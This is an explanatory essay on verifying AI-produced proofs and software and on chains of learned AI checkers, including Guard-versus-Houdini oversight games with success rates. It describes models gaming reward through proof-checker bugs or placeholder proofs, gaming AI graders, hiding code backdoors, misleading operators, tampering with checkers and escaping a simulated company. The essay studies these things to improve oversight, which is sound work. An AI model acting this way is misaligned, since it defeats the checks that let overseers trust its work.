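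Most of Lean's code helps people find and write proofs. It produces a fully spelled-out version of each proof and passes that to a small component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), which checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Lean's kernel has roughly 5,000 to 10,000 lines of C++. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a kernel of only about 400 lines. Hales and colleagues used HOL Light to check a proof about the densest way to stack spheres.

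With this division, a language model can write the proofs without anyone having to trust it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann is a little too confident, though, in calling it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a fault that can let a kernel accept an invalid proof. A model whose training rewarded accepted proofs might stumble on such a fault and exploit it.

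There are also easier ways to mislead people, such as using Lean's placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2 and notes that it would close any other goal too. Programmers need it for unfinished work. Anyone can detect a leftover "sorry" by asking Lean to list the assumptions behind a theorem, but it can go unnoticed if nobody does.

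### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is a Lean library of 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night.

Lean's users certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how, using four conditions from Xena's blog post:

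1. **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The library compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The library proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
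4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's own kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

The third condition is needed because it would be easy to hide a definition in 17 million lines that gives a familiar name a new meaning, and a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could then concern something trivial. The statement itself is short: for every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, if the zeta function equals zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this statement to Mathlib before anyone had a proof. So neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the statement that the checkers tested.

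For the fourth condition, the checkers read an export that contains only the proof as inert data. They didn't read Alpöge's source files because Lean source can run programs during compilation, much as a pickle file can during loading. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

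*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the export takes up 61.6 GB. The checker nanoda needed about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche needed 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. The proof contains a construction that older versions of con-leche and con-ron don't support, so they declined to give a verdict, as a checker should in that case.

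Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. This is not a problem, because people don't have to take Sutherland's results on trust. Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory and a fast enough processor can repeat the quickest check in a few minutes. The checkers work the same way whether a person or Claude wrote the proof.

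Anthropic had already released a proof of comparable size. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify.

A valid proof may establish a different result from the one readers have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a count from Xena's post that found 290 results with Lean code, about 38 of which had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960 in full, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Still, a reader who assumed that the code proved each paper's main theorem would have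 been wrong about 13% of the time, and a better kernel would not have prevented the mistake.

### Proofs about software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same method to programs. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem to have Claude prove security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. These tests feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of them into general statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements say that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of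 Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, and gives roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. An error like that made the no-crash statement false, so it could not be proved until somebody repaired the code. The theorem therefore covers the repaired version and does not protect people who still run the old one.

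The guarantees have other limits:

- They apply to programs for RISC-V processors, whereas most PCs use x86 chips and most phones use ARM. A different processor needs different machine code, and therefore another proof.
- They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux.
- They cover only the parts of each library that the chosen tests call.
- They rule out crashes but not wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy the specification.

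Other groups have started to remove the first limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. For ARM, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read old messages.

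AI gates could use this kind of proof directly, because a gate is ordinary software. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. Its engineers prove properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real program on the same inputs to look for differences, so the match between the two is tested but not proved.

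### Why the checker stays small

The three large results required very different amounts of trusted material besides the checker:

| Result | Length of the proof | What people have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | One sentence and the definitions it uses |
| 123 software libraries | About 180 million lines | 239 statements from fuzz tests, and models of RISC-V and Linux |
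| Signal's encryption code | About 6.5 million lines | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor behavior |

The checker stays small because the rules of logic are the same for every subject. Lean's kernel contains nothing about prime numbers. The definition of the zeta function is part of the input, and the kernel checks it by the same rules it would use for the definition of an ARM instruction. A longer proof takes more time to check but needs no new code in the checker.

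Specifications, unlike the checker, grow with what they cover. Each machine instruction and each security property needs its own definition, and somebody has to compare each definition with what it describes. The 26,000 trusted lines for Signal cover only one protocol on one type of processor, and they are already several times the size of a typical proof kernel.

Mistakes in a specification are also harder to notice. The checker stops at an invalid step in a proof, but a wrong definition usually just produces a theorem about something else. Contradictory definitions or assumptions are worse, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. If the packet filter's policy had listed both n ≥ 64 and n < 64 as assumptions, even a perfect checker would have accepted a proof that any filter was safe. Reviewers can guard against this by finding at least one real case that satisfies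 all the assumptions. They can also add bugs to a program on purpose, and if the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification and the choice of models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, which benefits if customers believe this, but the OpenAI papers and the Signal project support their argument.

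### From programs to the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), proposed extending proof-carrying code to AI, with hardware that would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance. This would replace the signature in verified boot with evidence about the program's behavior. But most of the harm people fear from AI happens outside the computer, so a proof about that harm needs a description of the world outside it.

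In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out what such a proof would require. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Take an AI that controls the gates of a reservoir:

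- **World model:** the water is 7 meters deep. Rivers and rain add at most 2 meters a day, and the gates remove whatever they release.
- **Specification:** the depth must not exceed 10 meters in the next three days.
- **Proposed plan:** release 1 meter a day.
- **Certificate:** the depth rises by at most 2 − 1 = 1 meter a day, so it is at most 8 meters after one day, 9 after two and 10 after three.

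A program can check this certificate by adding a few numbers, whatever kind of AI wrote the plan. If the AI had proposed releasing only half a meter a day, the depth could have reached 11.5 meters, and no valid certificate would have existed. The guarantee can also be a probability. If the inflow exceeds 2 meters on at most one day in a thousand, the chance that it does so within three days is at most 0.3%, so the plan is at least 99.7% likely to be safe.

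The black-box Simplex guard for 15 simulated F-16s already checked each sequence of commands against a model of the aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same with far richer models of the world, which AI systems would help write and people would review.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program Dalrymple designed. The program aims to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help build world models and proofs and let another AI act only within the limits they establish. ARIA planned to develop the mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them and test the result in areas such as electricity grids. In late 2025 it shifted the program's emphasis toward the tools. No group has yet published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI acting in an open environment.

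### What if the world model is false?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees about AI. The reservoir is a small example of this problem. If a storm brings 3 meters of water a day, the plan that passed the check leads to a depth of 13 meters.

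Defenders can reply that a model need not be accurate if it errs on the safe side. Engineers design bridges this way, using simplified equations and wide safety margins. The system can also compare the model's predictions with measurements as it runs. If a gauge shows 3 meters of inflow on the first day, the depth has reached only 9 meters, and a fallback controller that can release 4 meters a day still has time to lower it. The proof then has to show only that the system stays in the recoverable set until a person or an automatic check detects the error.

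This is a good reply for reservoirs, where the important quantities are few and measurable, but it helps less when nobody knows which quantities to measure. The reservoir model also leaves out the dam. Lowering the water very quickly can make the side of an earth dam slide, so a plan to lower it 5 meters overnight might get a valid certificate and still destroy the dam. A capable planner that searched millions of plans for the most profitable would be more likely to propose this than an incompetent one, because plans that look both safe and profitable are often ones where the model is wrong.

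### What if the specification is wrong?

The reservoir specification also omits the town downstream. Someone could add a maximum flow, then a minimum flow for the fish, then a reserve of drinking water. Each rule is easy to write, but nobody can prove that the list is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to cover only the worst outcomes, or to keep the system within narrow limits whose effects people already understand, so it doesn't need a complete list of human values. This approach seems right for a reservoir or a power grid, where engineers had written operating limits long before anyone proposed using AI. Such a specification gives up some performance for a guarantee, as the elliptical guard for the pendulum did.

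AI could write the specifications as well, but a model that chose both the theorem and the proof could choose an easy theorem. Chaudhuri and colleagues have one agent write the specifications with human guidance and other agents write the proofs, which count only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved specifications. People still have to understand what they approve. They often can in mathematics, because the statement of a famous conjecture is short and many experts already know it. The specification for an AI that runs part of a hospital would be long and new, and only a few people might ever read it closely.

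### What if the harm lies outside the proof?

A certificate covers only the outputs and effects that its authors modeled. For example, the reservoir's AI might also write a daily note to the engineer on duty. If the verifier checks the release plan but not the note, a misleading note could persuade the engineer to override the gates. The designers could close this gap by letting the AI output only numbers, but that would make it less useful.

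The method can also be too slow. Claude spent 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem, and an agent that acts every few seconds can't wait for a difficult proof before each step. Designers can avoid the delay by proving once, in advance, that a simple guard is sound and then running the guard. But this doesn't work for harms like the bank assistant's misleading advice, for which no simple guard exists.

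## Can trust be passed upward through learned checkers?

No short program can tell whether a bank's AI assistant has misled a customer, so that check probably needs a language model, which must itself be checked. A boot chain handles a similar problem in stages, with each program checking a larger one. An AI developer could try the same arrangement, with a fixed first layer checking a small learned checker that people had studied closely, the small checker checking a larger model, and so on.

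### Iterated amplification

This idea goes back to iterated amplification, a training method for tasks that are too complicated for any person to judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle:

1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
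3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, without help.
5. The person starts again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Later the person mostly coordinates copies of the model. As long as the person and the copies together do a little better than a single copy, the model always has something better to imitate.

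Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real-world problems this way.

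In that version the team only teaches. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes another in which the team also inspects the model whenever training changes it, so each system helps to oversee the next. The argument for this is a form of induction. Call the first system A(0), the next A(1), and so on:

- **Starting point:** A(0) is trustworthy.
- **Inductive step:** if A(n) is trustworthy, people working with A(n) can build A(n+1) and make sure that it is trustworthy too.

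If both claims are true, every system in the series is trustworthy. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano described the plan as building weak agents without "problematic optimization", combining them in a way that adds capability but no new problematic optimization, and repeating. Problematic optimization means roughly that a system is working toward something harmful.

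The inductive step is plausible only if a "trustworthy" system both behaves well and judges its successor well, including whether that successor will judge its own successor well. Good behavior alone isn't enough, because a weak system may behave well just because it can't do much damage, and its stronger successor won't have that limitation.

Otherwise a fault can pass every check. Suppose each system uses ten times as much electricity as the one before, starting at one watt, and no checker counts this as a fault. The first few systems are harmless, but A(10) passes the same check and needs 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

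### Ten links at 95%

A chain of learned checkers follows the same rule as the AEGIS recurrence, in which one failed check makes every level above it untrustworthy, but its checks are much less reliable than those of a boot stage, which compares two hashes. With SHA-256, the chance that a randomly altered file has the expected hash is about 1 in 10^77, so ten such checks in a row are practically as reliable as one. Boot chains do fail, but usually because a key holder signed a bad program.

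A learned checker is right only with some probability. If p(i) is the probability that link i holds when all the links below it have held, then

P(whole chain holds) = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

If the links are independent and equally reliable, this gives:

| Each link holds | 10 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For ten links to hold 95% of the time, each one has to hold about 99.5% of the time.

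A developer could try to make each link more reliable by taking smaller steps, so that no checker has to judge a system much more capable than itself, but the chain would then need more links.

### Do the links fail independently?

Trust probably can't be passed upward through learned checkers, because a mistaken belief in one system could easily turn up in the next. Developers train most language models on much of the same text and with similar methods. In iterated amplification, the models are even more closely connected, because each one learns to imitate a team that includes copies of its predecessor.

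A chain can be more likely to hold when its links fail in the same situations. If each of the ten links holds in 95% of situations and all ten fail in the same 5%, the chain holds 95% of the time. If no two links ever fail in the same situation, their failures add up to 50% and the chain holds only half the time. If the links fail independently, it holds about 60% of the time.

But backup checkers help much less when they make the same errors. Suppose a developer puts three checkers on one link, any of which can stop a bad model, and each misses 5% of bad models. If their errors are independent, all three miss about 1 bad model in 8,000. If they all miss the same models, that rises to 1 in 20, and the second and third checkers add nothing. He and Yu's panel of models from different developers is meant to avoid such shared errors.

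The 95% figure could also be wrong. People would have to estimate it from tests, and a new kind of deception might get past both the tests and the checkers. If it were really 80% for every link, the ten-link chain would hold about 11% of the time.

Training can make this worse, since a model that trains against a checker learns to do whatever the checker approves of. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a model that behaved this way would be a poor candidate for a chain in which AI graders make every decision.

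### Four games between a guard and an escape artist

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the links. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a stronger model called Houdini that tries to defeat it. Each gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

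With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11.

A model has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They propose that as general ability increases, skill in a role stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

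They ran four games and used the results to calculate how well a chain of Guards would do against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue a judge into the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that an auditor will read | 10.0% |
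| Wargames | Escape from a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

These results are poor, and they get worse as the gap grows. Even the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The percentages already assume the best number of steps. In a chain, the Guard first faces a Houdini only slightly more capable than itself. If the Guard wins, that Houdini counts as trusted and becomes the next Guard, and the chain succeeds only if every step does.

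Whether extra steps help depends mainly on how well a Guard does against a Houdini of the same general ability. The formula is easy to apply if skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability. In the table below, the Guard has a 1,000-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini in the easier game and a 200-point advantage in the harder one.

| Steps | Harder game, final Houdini 500 points above the first Guard | Easier game, final Houdini 2,000 points above |
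|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 5 | 11% | 86% |
| 10 | 3% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 89% |

With ten steps in the easier game, each Houdini is 200 points more capable than its Guard, but the Guard's advantage still leaves it 800 points ahead, so it wins 99% of the time. The chance of winning all ten steps is 91%. In the harder game, even tiny steps would leave the Guard at most 200 points ahead. It would lose about a quarter of the time, so a long chain would almost certainly fail. If the Guard has no advantage, Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best.

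Small steps can make up for a very large gap, but only where checking is already much easier than cheating. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis, and the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it helped the Houdinis more, and two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, with one step best beyond it. The stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a faulty program that worked, but they didn't hide their faults any better.

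The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by multiplying the single-step results. They note that dependence between steps could compound the errors or reduce them. They also told the models to be deceptive, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently. The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far more capable in both roles.

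A developer would also have to repeat the process. If a full chain succeeds 95% of the time and its uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% by the 14th use.

### Can models judge safety research?

Much of the work of overseeing a stronger model can't be scored by who wins, as a game of Mafia can, because nobody can check whether a proposed safety method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

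Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested one part of this work, telling a good proposal for safety research from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, four to each proposal, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal as the better one 77% of the time.

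The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Almost every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But even the latest models in the test did not come close to the researchers' 77%.

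The models also shared some biases. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Shared biases like these are a reason to doubt that several models would make independent checkers.

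*TASTE* has weaknesses as a measure of oversight. A commenter on the LessWrong version estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objects that the models couldn't search the web. The answers treated as correct are also only opinions. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see who was right. It would be a mistake to put 60% into the chain formula, because a real check might combine many judgments, some of them much easier. The result still counts against a chain that relies on models to decide which safety work is worth doing.

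Models do much better when an experiment can answer the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each task, with an advantage equivalent to 2.3 times as much computing power (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing what to work on seems harder. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers researchers later published, and found that the models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

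Safety research shows the same contrast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks measured whether a method worked. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that developers can give such tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can verify the score, but that people still have to choose which scores matter.

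This suggests a way to shorten the chain. If a fixed test can decide a question, errors by the learned checkers below can't affect the answer. The test still has to measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues checked whether their best methods merely suited their benchmarks by trying them on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations.

### What the fixed layer can still do

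A fixed first layer can make sure that a judgment comes from the learned checker people chose, though it can't improve that checker's judgment. Before each check, it can compare the hashes of the checker's weights and instructions with approved values, and confirm that nobody has changed the score a model needs to pass. It can also pass the larger model's output straight to the checker, so that the larger model can't substitute a cleaner version. Without these precautions, an intruder, or a model with access to the server, could install a checker that approves everything, and the 95% figure would no longer apply.

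The layer can also protect the record of each decision by chaining hashes, as a PC's security chip does in measured boot:

h(k) = hash(h(k−1), record k)

Suppose the layer has stored 1,000 decisions and an intruder changes number 400 from "reject" to "approve". Every hash from h(400) to h(1000) is now wrong. The intruder can recompute them all, but the new h(1000) won't match a copy of the original that the layer has already sent to another machine. The copy also reveals whether anyone has deleted records from the end. It can't protect records added after it was sent, so the layer has to send new copies often, to a machine that the models can't write to.

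If the records are intact, people can measure how reliable each checker in a chain is, at least in cases where they later learn the right answer. If a checker gets 59 randomly chosen cases right in a row, they can be 95% confident that it is right at least 95% of the time. For a chain of ten checkers to be that reliable overall, each would need to be right 99.5% of the time, and showing this with the same confidence takes 598 correct cases in a row.

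The records also help after a failure. If the third checker in a chain turns out to be faulty, the records show which models it approved and which models those approved in turn. All of these models need checking again, just as an altered boot sector casts doubt on everything that started after it.
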